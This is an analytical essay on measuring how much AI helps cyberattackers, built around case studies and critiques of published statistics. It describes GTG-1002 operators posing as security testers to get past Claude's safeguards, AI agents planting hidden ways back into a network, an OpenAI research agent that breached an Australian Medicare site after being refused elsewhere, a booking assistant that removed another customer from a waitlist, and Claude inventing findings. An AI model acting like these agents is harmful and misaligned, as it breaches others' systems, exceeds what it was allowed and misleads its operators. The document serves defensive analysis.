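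That might be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Phishing's share can stay the same while the number of phishing breaches rises, as long as breaches by other routes grow at the same rate. Verizon also compared totals, so the people in Anthropic's data may not have caused any of the breaches in Verizon's.

A better method would be to match individual accounts to individual breaches, using details that both sides hold, such as email addresses, server addresses, pieces of code and times. This is sometimes possible. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a ChatGPT account whose email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The wider activity matched groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. OpenAI judged that ChatGPT had mainly made these users slightly more efficient, particularly at writing phishing messages and fixing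 their tools.

With enough matched cases, analysts could learn how often a request for malware leads to a breach, which weakness the attacker then exploits, and whether routine defences would have prevented it. They could also compare these breaches with similar ones that match no AI account. This comparison would tend to underestimate AI's effect unless several companies took part, because some attackers counted as working without AI would be using another company's model. In an invented example, attackers need 4 hours to steal data with AI and 10 without it. If 40% of the group counted as working without AI actually used it, the group's average would be 7.6 hours, and AI would appear to save 3.6 hours instead of 6.

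Bans could provide a better comparison, because they take a model away from people who chose to use it. If Anthropic banned an account belonging to a known group, investigators could check whether the group's attacks became slower or less frequent than those of similar groups. This would measure only the uplift from one company's models, since the group could switch to another's. Companies are most likely to notice attackers during unusually active periods, so the attacks might have declined even without a ban. Comparing groups that were equally active but banned at different times would help to separate the effect of the ban from this decline.

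Anthropic already shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners in some cases, but matching accounts to breaches would still miss many breaches. Some victims never notice an intrusion, and others don't keep the logs that investigators would need. A ban that stops an attack leaves no breach to find. If analysts treated every unmatched account as a failed attack, they would count the attacks that Anthropic stopped as evidence that AI didn't help.

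## Case reports: four incidents examined step by step

Case reports, in which an investigator describes one incident or campaign, give the closest view of AI in a real attack until AI companies and investigators routinely match user accounts to breaches. A good report shows which stages the attacker used AI for and which weaknesses they exploited. The analyst still has to estimate what the attacker would have done without AI, which is easier one stage at a time.

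### A procedure for one incident

An analyst can work through an incident in six steps:

1. List the stages of the attack, including any that failed.
2. Grade the evidence that the attacker used AI at each stage. Records of the AI's work, such as an AI company's logs or the attacker's saved prompts, are strong evidence. Traces in code or files are moderate evidence. The speed of the attack and the attacker's word are weak evidence.
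3. Name the attacker's next best substitute for AI at that stage, such as a free tool, a rented service or a colleague.
4. Estimate how much time, skill and labour the stage would have taken with that substitute.
5. Name a control that would have stopped the stage and that the victim could realistically have had.
6. State what remains unknown.

Failed stages belong on the list because they show which controls worked and what the attacker could not do even with AI.

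The investigator then has to combine the answers for each stage. AI was necessary for the breach if the attacker would have failed at any essential stage without it. In a hypothetical intrusion with five essential stages, the investigator thinks the attacker would have had a 90% chance of completing each one without AI. If those chances are independent, the attacker would have had a 59% chance of completing all five. The probability that AI was necessary is then 41%, even though the attacker would probably have completed any one stage without it. If the investigator's only doubt is whether the attacker was skilled enough in general, the attacker would have either completed all five stages or failed at all of them, and the probability that AI was necessary is 10%.

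### Signs that an attacker used AI

Some of the evidence for step 2 comes from the attacker's code. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an account by Amazon's cloud division of attacks on company firewalls, describes signs of AI in the attacker's programs. Comments only repeated the names of functions, the code was better formatted than it was designed, and it broke on unusual input. Human beginners also write clumsy code, so these signs suggest but don't prove that AI wrote the programs, and they aren't evidence that AI ran the attack.

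Files left behind during the attack can be better evidence. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware intrusion in which investigators found structured notes that agents had used to pass information to one another, and simultaneous calls to several AI models. An attacker who had only asked a chatbot for a script in advance would have had no reason to produce either.

Speed is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) treats sustained rates of several operations per second as proof that its model Claude was working autonomously and not just advising a person. Anthropic could reasonably infer this because it already knew that the attacker was using Claude. A victim who sees only network traffic can't infer it from speed alone, because an ordinary script can be just as fast. To illustrate with invented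 figures, if 80% of intrusions run by AI agents and 40% of other intrusions include rapid bursts of requests, an investigator who initially thought an agent was 50% likely should raise that to 67% after seeing such a burst.

All of these signs are easier to find when the attacker is careless. AWS describes the signs it found in the code as typical of AI output with little refinement, so a good programmer could remove them. Investigators who rely on such signs will miss many skilled users of AI and may conclude that AI mostly helps the unskilled.

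### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These are firewalls, made by Fortinet, that control the traffic entering and leaving a network. The attacker looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, then tried commonly reused passwords on them. The victims had not required a second proof of identity. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

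AWS judged that the attacker was one person or a small group, motivated by money and with low to medium skill. AWS knows a lot about the attacker's methods because the attacker left plans, code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.

| Stage | Evidence of AI use | Next best substitute | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Moderate: code for mass scanning looks AI-written | Ready-made scanners, or access bought from a broker | Closed management ports, strong authentication |
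| Reading the stolen firewall settings | Moderate: AI-assisted scripts | A hired programmer, or slower work by hand | Different passwords for the firewall and the network behind it |
| Discovery | Moderate: a custom tool with signs of AI | The open-source scanners that the tool itself ran | Barriers between parts of the network |
| Lateral movement | Strong: AI-written plans and a request about a live victim | Published guides, or a more skilled partner | Patching, unique administrator passwords |
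| Reaching the backup servers | Moderate: many scripts look AI-written | Published attack code | Patched and isolated backups |

AI probably added little at initial access. Scanners have long been able to find exposed devices and try passwords on them, and AWS assessed that this attacker had little trouble running standard attack tools and automating routine tasks. A larger campaign against the same product suggests that the method scales well. Greig (2026), in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*, reports that attackers using reused or leaked credentials and automated scripts compromised more than 86,000 FortiGate devices across 194 countries, over 140 times as many as in the AWS case. The comparison is imperfect because the FortiBleed campaign went on for months, involved several groups and may have used AI too. Brokers involved in the campaign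 were selling access to ransomware groups, so the AWS attacker could also have bought access instead of using AI to get it.

AI seems to have mattered more after the attacker got in. Hundreds of stolen configuration files are of little use until someone decrypts and sorts them, and each network behind a firewall is different and has to be explored separately. The attacker had AI write tools for both jobs in several programming languages. AWS thinks a toolkit of that size would normally indicate a well-resourced development team. That may overstate the work involved, since much of the code just connected existing open-source tools, but a competent programmer would probably still have needed weeks to write it. The attacker lacked the skill to write it and, as far as anyone knows, had no programmer to hire.

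The attacker also used a second AI service for advice while inside particular networks. In one case they gave it the complete layout of a victim's internal network, along with working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach systems that their existing tools could not.

The figure of 600 devices therefore counts successes at the stage where AI probably mattered least. A better measure of uplift would be the number of networks in which the attacker got further, but AWS says only that the attacker took control of the account systems of "multiple" organisations. In an invented example, the attacker gets into 600 firewalls and the account systems of 20 organisations with AI, but would have got into 500 firewalls and the account systems of 5 organisations without it. AI's attributable fraction would then be 17% for the firewalls and 75% for the account systems.

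The attacker's notes describe attempts that failed because services were patched, ports were closed or the flaws didn't apply to the victim's version of the software. In one confirmed victim's network, the attacker concluded that the main targets were well protected. AI could produce technically accurate commands, but the attacker could not adapt when conditions differed from the plan, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

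This comes close to one half of the crossed experiment described earlier, because the attacker and the AI stayed the same while the defences varied. It suggests that ordinary patching was enough to stop a weak attacker using the commercial models of early 2026. But patching was not randomly assigned, and firms that patch probably do other things well too. A newer model might also have worked around the obstacles that stopped this attacker.

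AWS has not named the models, and it relied on public sources to establish that the attacker had taken over organisations' account systems. The targeting of backups is consistent with preparing for ransomware, but when AWS published its post, it was too soon to know what the attacker would do with the access. Cybersecurity Dive dates the post to 20 February, two days after the last recorded activity.

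### The ransomware intrusion

In the Unit 42 case mentioned earlier, where an approval rule blocked a back door, the attacker was far more capable. They entered a large company's network through a public programming interface, used agents to search it, and took the master credentials for its systems. Unit 42 counted more than 50 MITRE ATT&CK techniques used in less than 10 hours, and estimates that human operators would normally need around two weeks to do the same work.

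| Stage | What happened | Next best substitute | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker got in through a public programming interface | Standard attack tools, or purchased access | A patched or restricted interface |
| Discovery | Agents mapped internal services and found passwords and tokens in source code | Free programs that search code for secrets | No secrets in code |
| Gaining higher privileges | Exposed tokens opened the store of master credentials | A skilled operator | Limited privileges for each token |
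| Securing the foothold | Agents created several separate ways back in, but could not plant one in the cloud configuration files | A skilled operator with more time | Mandatory approval of changes, which worked |
| Using the stolen access | The attacker ran work on the victim's own AI services | A paid or stolen AI account | Usage limits and alerts on AI services |

The evidence of AI use is good for the operation as a whole but uneven across stages. Unit 42 opens by describing a network breached "autonomously", but then says the attacker used agents *after* gaining initial access. It also says a person set the objectives and made the important decisions. So agents may have done little or nothing to get the attacker in, and the case is mainly evidence about what happened after that.

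#### Where the two weeks come from

Unit 42 gives no source for the two-week estimate. It is presumably the professional judgement of people who have seen many intrusions, so it deserves some weight, but the speed-up it implies depends on how the two weeks are counted. Two weeks of elapsed time is 336 hours, about 34 times the length of the attack. Ten eight-hour working days are 80 hours, only 8 times its length. Unit 42 also compares the impact with that of "multiple red teams", groups hired to test a company by attacking it. If, hypothetically, three teams of four people each worked those 80 hours, they would put in 960 hours of labour, or 96 times the length of the attack.

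A red team may also be the wrong comparison, because it has to stay within agreed limits, avoid damage and write up its findings, while an extortionist can take the shortest route to something worth a ransom. The agents in this case used more than 50 techniques partly because adding more took almost no extra effort. They also produced an 80-page audit of the company's security. A human attacker might have used 15, skipped the audit and finished in a few days. The most useful baseline would be how long this same attacker took before using agents, or how long similar groups took in Unit 42's other cases.

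How much the time saved helps an attacker depends on how likely the victim is to notice the intrusion. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has a 10% chance each day of detecting and removing an intruder. An attacker who needs two weeks has a 23% chance of finishing, while one who needs 10 hours has a 96% chance. If the daily chance of detection and removal is only 1%, those figures rise to 87% and over 99%. Speed therefore raises the attacker's chance of success by 73 percentage points at the more watchful company and by about 13 at the other. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which AI adds most against weak defences.

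The calculation assumes that detection depends on how much time passes. If it depends instead on how many suspicious actions the intruder takes, 50 techniques in 10 hours could set off as many alarms as 50 in two weeks, and speed would only shorten the time left to respond. Unit 42 has not published when the company first noticed the intruder, so outsiders can't tell which applies.

#### What the attacker's statement is worth

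During ransom negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that they had used leading AI models and agent software built for attacks. They had an obvious motive for saying so, because a victim who believes that AI has searched every system may pay sooner. They might also have wanted to impress other criminals.

The attacker's statement is probably true, because it agrees with the agents' notes and the calls to AI models, which Unit 42 found independently. It would be weak evidence by itself, and it adds little here because those traces would have shown the use of agents anyway. Even an honest attacker could only confirm that AI did the work, which doesn't establish whether the attacker would have managed without it. On that question, Unit 42 judged that the attack needed no unknown flaw and no exceptional skill.

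The company's own weaknesses are better established. Passwords and tokens in source code made every later step possible, and a human attacker could have used them just as well. Removing them might have stopped the attack, or the agents might have looked for another route, which they could have tried quickly.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The system divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be about one target in six if a handful means five.

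| Stage | Claude's part | Human operators' part | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Almost none | Chose targets, built the system, posed as security testers | Anthropic's safeguards, which the pose got past at first |
| Initial access | Found flaws, wrote and tested attack code | Approved its use | Fixing the flaws |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what they opened | Approved access to sensitive systems | Credentials that work on only one system |
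| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Approved what to take | Limited database privileges, alerts on bulk copying |

The evidence that AI did the work is stronger here than in the other three cases, because Anthropic could see the requests and Claude's responses. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but the figure is hard to interpret because it does not say whether it counted tasks, requests or hours. Two examples give times. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. In both examples, the person's share of the total time was between 1% and 14%.

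None of these percentages measures uplift. A scanner left running overnight also does nearly all the work by time, but its owner could probably have managed with a different scanner. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Claude's contribution was deciding which tool to run next and reading the results, which previously took trained people.

GTG-1002's next best substitute for AI was more human operators. Anthropic says that AI let the group reach a scale usually associated with state campaigns, but it also says that this was a state campaign and that the group was well resourced and professionally coordinated. A government could probably have carried out any one of the intrusions with its own staff, so AI mainly saved labour and let the group attack more targets at once.

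An invented example shows how large that could be. If each of the 30 targets needs 40 hours of skilled work, the whole campaign takes 1,200 hours without AI. If people do only 15% of the work, they spend 180 hours. A team of five, each working 36 hours a week, would finish in one week instead of nearly seven.

Claude's errors would reduce the saving. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. If checking takes another four hours per target, the human work in the example rises from 180 hours to 300, and the saving falls from nearly sevenfold to fourfold. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which was a fair description of the models of 2025.

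Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one. The campaign is poor evidence for that, because its operators were experienced enough to build the system that made Claude useful. The FortiGate attacker, who had AI but lacked that ability, got stuck whenever a plan failed.

Outsiders can check very little of this account. They cannot test the 80% to 90% figure, the number of intrusions or the attribution to China, because Anthropic named no victims and published no server addresses or other technical traces that another company could look for in its own records. AWS, by comparison, published two of its attacker's addresses. Anthropic did share information with authorities and partners. It is also unknown which defences stopped Claude at the roughly 25 organisations where no intrusion was confirmed, which would be the most useful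 thing to learn.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In the fourth case, nobody had asked for an attack. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia as part of an internal evaluation. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes how the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. The agent then broke into a public website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

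OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or credentials. OpenAI's records of the run are strong evidence that AI did all of this, and the agency later confirmed the flaw.

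The same thing had happened on a smaller scale at a gym. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes press reports of an AI assistant that altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had wanted a booking but had not approved the method.

As with the Hugging Face breach, no attacker was using the agent, so an analyst can't estimate uplift by imagining the same attacker with other tools. Any estimate depends on what the analyst substitutes for the agent.

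| Instead of the agent | Would someone have broken into the Medicare site that day? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| A human researcher with the same question | Almost certainly not |
| An agent that stops when a site refuses access | No |
| A person trying to break in with ordinary tools | Quite possibly |

AI was necessary for the breach by the first three comparisons. The fourth concerns ability, and here AI may have added little. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had some interest in playing down what its model could do, but the flaw as described is consistent with Kwon's view, since a server that accepts instructions from strangers is a familiar kind of weakness.

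The agent's contribution was to make the attempt. Caruana (2026), in *Stop saying AI hacked the system*, argues that in cases like these AI only found existing weaknesses, and that the systems' owners should answer for them. He is right about the weakness, and Services Australia could have fixed it. But he also says that AI "accelerates the process", which doesn't fit this case because there was no process to accelerate. The weakness might have stayed unused for years if the agent had accepted the health institute's refusal.

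Models of criminals leave out this kind of volume uplift, because the agent was not pursuing profit and nobody chose the target. It could be significant even if such behaviour is very rare, since a company that runs agents billions of times would still regularly cause unintended intrusions. Information Age reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving agents that took unintended actions. The company's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, so the rate may be around one organisation for every ten million runs or more. This is only a rough estimate, because the review was still going on and the Medicare agent had fewer safeguards than a public product.

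Controls on both sides could have helped. Secure handling of requests would have protected the server. OpenAI could have restricted the websites the agent was able to act on, and ASD recommends that a person approve an agent's actions when they involve other people's services. Monitoring evidently did not work. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. Nobody there opened the email for almost 36 hours. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email.

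ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that this was thought to be the first time an AI agent had broken into a government site. Anthropic had already reported that Claude got into government systems for GTG-1002, so the claim can be true only of agents acting without instructions to attack. It is not known whether other people had used the same flaw before June, or how many similar breaches by other companies' agents have gone unnoticed.

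### What the four cases have in common

In every case where the weakness is known, a competent human could have exploited it with familiar methods. The victims had guessable passwords, secrets in their source code, or a server that accepted requests from unverified users. None of the four accounts describes AI inventing a new kind of attack.

However, AI replaced something different in each case. It gave the FortiGate attacker skills they lacked, saved the ransomware attacker time, and saved GTG-1002 labour. In the Medicare case, it replaced the decision to attack. An average of the four would be meaningless, and a policy that worked against one might do nothing about another. Bans on suspicious accounts might have slowed the FortiGate attacker but would not have stopped an agent that OpenAI itself was running.

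Controls often redirected the attack instead of ending it. The FortiGate attacker left hardened networks for weaker ones. The health institute's defences held, and the agent then went to the Medicare site. In the ransomware case, mandatory approval kept a back door out of the cloud configuration files, but the agents had set up other ways back in. The controls clearly protected the systems they covered, but how much they reduced the total harm is uncertain because some of it happened elsewhere.

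In the three deliberate attacks, AI was most useful after initial access, but few of the accounts that Anthropic banned used Claude for lateral movement. Both findings can be correct, because investigators write up the cases that surprise them, so those cases may not be typical.

### Limits of case reports

That selection is severe. GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100, while the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied averaged 46.8.

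Cases also come to light for reasons that have little to do with their importance. AWS could describe the FortiGate attacker in detail because the attacker left files on an open server. Investigators learned about FortiBleed after its operators exposed a server of their own. Anthropic could study GTG-1002 because the group used Claude rather than a model on its own machines.

Most of the investigators also sell products or services. Unit 42 ends its account by recommending its own service against AI-driven attacks, which gives it a reason to stress speed. Anthropic argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to GTG-1002 also make it crucial for defence. AWS recommends several of its own products, but its main advice is to close management ports, use strong authentication and patch, and firms can do most of this without buying anything from Amazon. That makes its conclusion about basic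 weaknesses easier to trust than a vendor's claim that only AI can stop AI. OpenAI was in a different position because it was explaining its own agent's behaviour to an angry parliament.

The most important evidence missing for measuring uplift is a similar attack by a similar attacker without AI. FortiBleed comes closest, but it covers only the first stage of one case. Incident response companies could find better matches in their own files. Unit 42, for instance, could take earlier ransomware cases that began through a similar interface at companies of similar size, exclude any with signs of AI, and publish how long each stage took. Undetected AI use in those cases would reduce the measured difference, but the published times would still be a much better baseline than an unexplained estimate of two weeks.

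## Counting AI-enabled incidents and reading the trends

Case reports can't show how often attackers use AI. That takes a count, and published counts of "AI-enabled" attacks differ enormously, partly because the label can mean any of three things:

- The group behind the attack has used AI at some time.
- The group used AI in this attack.
- The attack would have failed, or never happened, without AI.

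Suppose a gang carries out 100 attacks in a year, uses AI in 30 of them, and could not have carried out 5 of those without it (these figures are invented). AI uplift is measured by the 5 attacks that needed AI. Counting every attack in which the gang used AI gives 30, and counting every attack by a gang that uses AI gives 100, though all three figures could be reported as "AI-enabled attacks".

The first definition is the easiest to apply, since one piece of evidence about a group is enough to label all its attacks AI-enabled. But a group that has used a chatbot once keeps the label forever, so the share of attacks counted as AI-enabled will approach 100% as more criminals try AI, even if it doesn't help them.

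The second definition requires evidence from each attack, and investigators often don't look for it or can't find it. If they check 40 of 100 incidents and find AI in 10, a headline could report 10% of all incidents or 25% of those checked. Even if every check was accurate, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, because any number of the 60 unchecked incidents could have involved AI.

The third requires an estimate of what the attacker would have done without AI, as in the case reports. Few organisations that publish totals attempt one.

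### The paper that called 80% of ransomware AI-driven

A widely criticised paper from April 2025 used the first definition. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups using AI were behind 80.83% of recorded ransomware events. Two of its four authors were at MIT's Sloan business school, and two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

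The paper labelled eight groups "AI-enabled", with a footnoted source for each, and added up all their attacks in 2024, which came to 2,272 out of 2,811. It didn't check whether the attackers had used AI in any particular attack.

| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government overview of the group |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government overview of the group |
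| Akira | 314 | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government overview of the group |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | US government overview of the group |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Research article on the group's use of AI |

Only the titles for Akira and FunkSec mention AI, and the Akira title is about the future. FunkSec's 74 attacks are less than 3% of the total.

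The denominator is also doubtful. The paper calls 2,811 the total number of recorded ransomware events, but it is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks in a later table of the top ten "AI associated" groups. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the share of those ten groups' attacks carried out by eight of them (all but Play and Medusa), rather than a share of all ransomware attacks. If all ten groups are associated with AI, as the table's title indicates, the same method would give 100%.

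The paper also describes ordinary features of malicious software as AI. It says that LockBit's ransomware uses AI to choose when to encrypt files, often at night or at weekends, which any program can do by checking the time. It even lists WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, as AI-powered attacks.

Security researchers objected strongly. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, who called the paper "almost complete nonsense". He said it gave no evidence for its claims about almost every major group. He monitored many of these groups himself, he said, and the claims were untrue. He also noted that the paper treated Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as AI-driven.

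Marcus Hutchins made similar points in a LinkedIn post. He said the paper counted any group known to use AI for anything and never explained how the researchers knew. He had tracked many of the groups in his job and said that they did not use AI and that several had died out before 2023. His objections about definition and evidence apply to the paper's headline figure. His point about defunct groups applies more to its examples of AI-powered ransomware, since all eight groups in the count have attacks listed for 2024.

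MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was being updated in response to recent reviews. According to Techzine, critics also pointed to a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes the removal as temporary.

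Michael Siegel, who co-wrote the paper, told reporters that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. He is right about the need for measurement. An increase in AI use is plausible, but the paper's table doesn't support it. The eight groups carried out 2,262 attacks in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024, while their share of the ten groups' attacks fell from 82% to 81%. Because the method labels each group only once, it can't detect growing use of AI within a group.

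### How Verizon's 31% became an AI statistic

Verizon reported that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. That figure includes attacks with and without AI, but within days several outlets presented it as a statistic about AI.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) encourages readers to link the rise in vulnerability exploitation to AI. It says that 31% of breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world", and that exploitation had overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the DBIR's 19 years, at the same time as "AI-detected vulnerabilities are in the news".

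Reuters joined the two halves of that sentence in *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (Shepardson, 2026), reporting that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had surpassed stolen credentials in data breaches. Verizon had compared *all* exploited vulnerabilities with stolen credentials and hadn't counted how many of those vulnerabilities AI had detected. GMA News' version of the story, *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says*, dropped the sentence about "AI-detected vulnerabilities" but kept "AI-related" in the headline.

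The security news site Hackread reported that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches. Thailand's national cyber response team, ThaiCERT, then published *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), citing Hackread. The notice's text correctly describes the 31% as breaches involving software flaws, but its headline attributes them to AI.

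The true share of breaches involving AI could be lower or higher than 31%. Many attackers who exploited flaws may not have used AI, while some who sent phishing emails or logged in with stolen passwords probably did.

### What CrowdStrike's 89% counts

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says that attacks "by AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks 281 groups of attackers, applies the label to groups that have integrated AI into their operations, so the figure seems to count all of those groups' attacks, including any made without AI. The headline of CrowdStrike's press release (2026) shortened this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which implies that the attacks themselves used AI.

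One gang's numbers support this reading. The report's chart of AI threats shows four groups whose incidents rose by 16% to 134%. The 134% is the same as the rise in *all* the intrusions that CrowdStrike observed by PUNK SPIDER, its name for the most active ransomware gang of 2025. There were 198 that year, up from about 85. CrowdStrike says the gang used AI-written scripts to collect credentials and destroy evidence, but not how many of the 198 intrusions involved them.

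The report doesn't give the number of attacks in either year or list the groups included. Interpreting the 89% increase also requires knowing how much attacks by other groups grew. For example, if AI-enabled groups went from 100 attacks to 189 while other groups carried out 1,000 in both years, the AI-enabled share would rise from 9% to 16%. If the other groups' attacks also grew by 89%, the share would stay the same, and there would be no sign that AI made any difference.

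The trend also depends on how groups get onto the list. If CrowdStrike adds new groups each year, the total can rise without any group attacking more. If it uses the same groups for both years but picks them on evidence from 2025, it will tend to pick the ones that were busiest that year. For example, if 2% of intrusions left visible signs of AI, investigators would have an 18% chance of spotting AI use by a group with 10 intrusions and a 98% chance for a group with 200. Groups that happened to grow would be more likely to get the label, so "AI-enabled" groups would show growth even if AI did not help them.

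CrowdStrike may have avoided these problems, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check. The press release misstates another figure. The report says the number of vulnerabilities exploited before public disclosure rose by 42%, whereas the release says 42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before disclosure.

### Breakout times before and after ChatGPT

People often cite faster attacks as evidence of AI. The usual measure is breakout time, the time from initial access to the attacker's first move to another machine or a higher privilege. CrowdStrike's averages for financially motivated attackers are:

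| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

CrowdStrike describes the last change as a 65% increase in speed (48 divided by 29 is about 1.65), which is the same as a 40% fall in time.

In his MalwareTech article, Hutchins argues that breakout times were already falling steadily before generative AI. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late for attackers to have used it to cause the first drop in the table. He is right that CrowdStrike offers little evidence that AI caused the later drops. But only one of the four drops came before ChatGPT, and it was the smallest in percentage terms. A single drop is weak evidence of an earlier trend, so these figures don't rule out that AI sped up the decline.

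Better defence can also lower the average without any attacker getting faster, because the average covers only intruders who break out. Suppose four intruders would need 10, 30, 60 and 100 minutes to break out, an average of 50. If defenders learn to remove anyone still on the first machine after 50 minutes, only the two fastest break out, and the average drops to 20.

The mix of attacks has also changed. The share of CrowdStrike's detections that involved no malware rose from 51% in 2020 to 82% in 2025. An attacker who talks an employee into granting remote access, or logs in with a valid password, may be able to move on quickly without AI.

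CrowdStrike (2026) announced its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* in August without a new average breakout time, so it doesn't extend the series. It did report that, for flaws with public exploit code, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) adds that earlier editions counted only intrusions in which a person was at the keyboard, while the 2026 edition includes automated attacks. That is sensible now that agents can run attacks, but a jump in the totals could come from the new method.

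The same release says that alerts triggered by AI agents *grew* at 2.5 times the rate of alerts triggered by people. The headline of Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) restates this as agents triggering risky behaviour at 2.5 times the rate of people. If agents' alerts rose from 100 to 150 and people's from 10,000 to 12,000 (invented figures), the release's statement would be true, but people would still trigger 80 times as many alerts as agents.

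### More breaches through software flaws

Vulnerability exploitation rose from 20% to 31% of entry routes in a year, according to TechTarget. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) says the figures cover November 2023 to October 2024 and November 2024 to October 2025. Both periods came after ChatGPT's release and before the strongest hacking models, so comparing them does not show how attacks differ with and without AI.

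The share of breaches that come through software flaws can rise because those breaches increase or because others decrease. With 100 breaches in the first year, 20 of them through flaws, the share would reach 31% if breaches through flaws rose to about 36, an 80% increase, while the other 80 stayed the same. It would also reach 31% if breaches through flaws stayed at 20 and the others fell to about 45. Attackers might also have exploited more flaws because firms were fixing fewer of them. TechTarget reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

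### Twice as many flaws

The number of recorded vulnerabilities has risen much faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

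The share of flaws that are exploited has held steady, so the number exploited has doubled along with the total. At a share of 1.4%, CVE.ICU's figures imply about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and about 1,370 so far in 2026.

Direct counts don't yet confirm such a large rise. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several lists of exploited flaws, shows 674 new entries in the first eight months of 2026. VulnCheck's list grew by 884 in all of 2025, or about 590 in eight months. That suggests a rise of about 14%, though the comparison is rough because the lists differ. Recorded flaws rose by roughly 80% on the same basis.

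There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- Much of the surge in recorded flaws came after August, so exploitation may not have caught up.
- The percentages may count different things. CyberScoop reports that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, which is about 1%. Those make up only about half of the 884 that VulnCheck added, because the list also includes older flaws.
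- More organisations can now issue the official numbers under which flaws are recorded. Zero Day Clock says that this inflated the total but not the lists of exploited flaws, and it refuses to divide one count by the other.

An analyst could deal with the last problem by comparing only organisations that issued numbers in both years, because Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks the totals down by reporting organisation.

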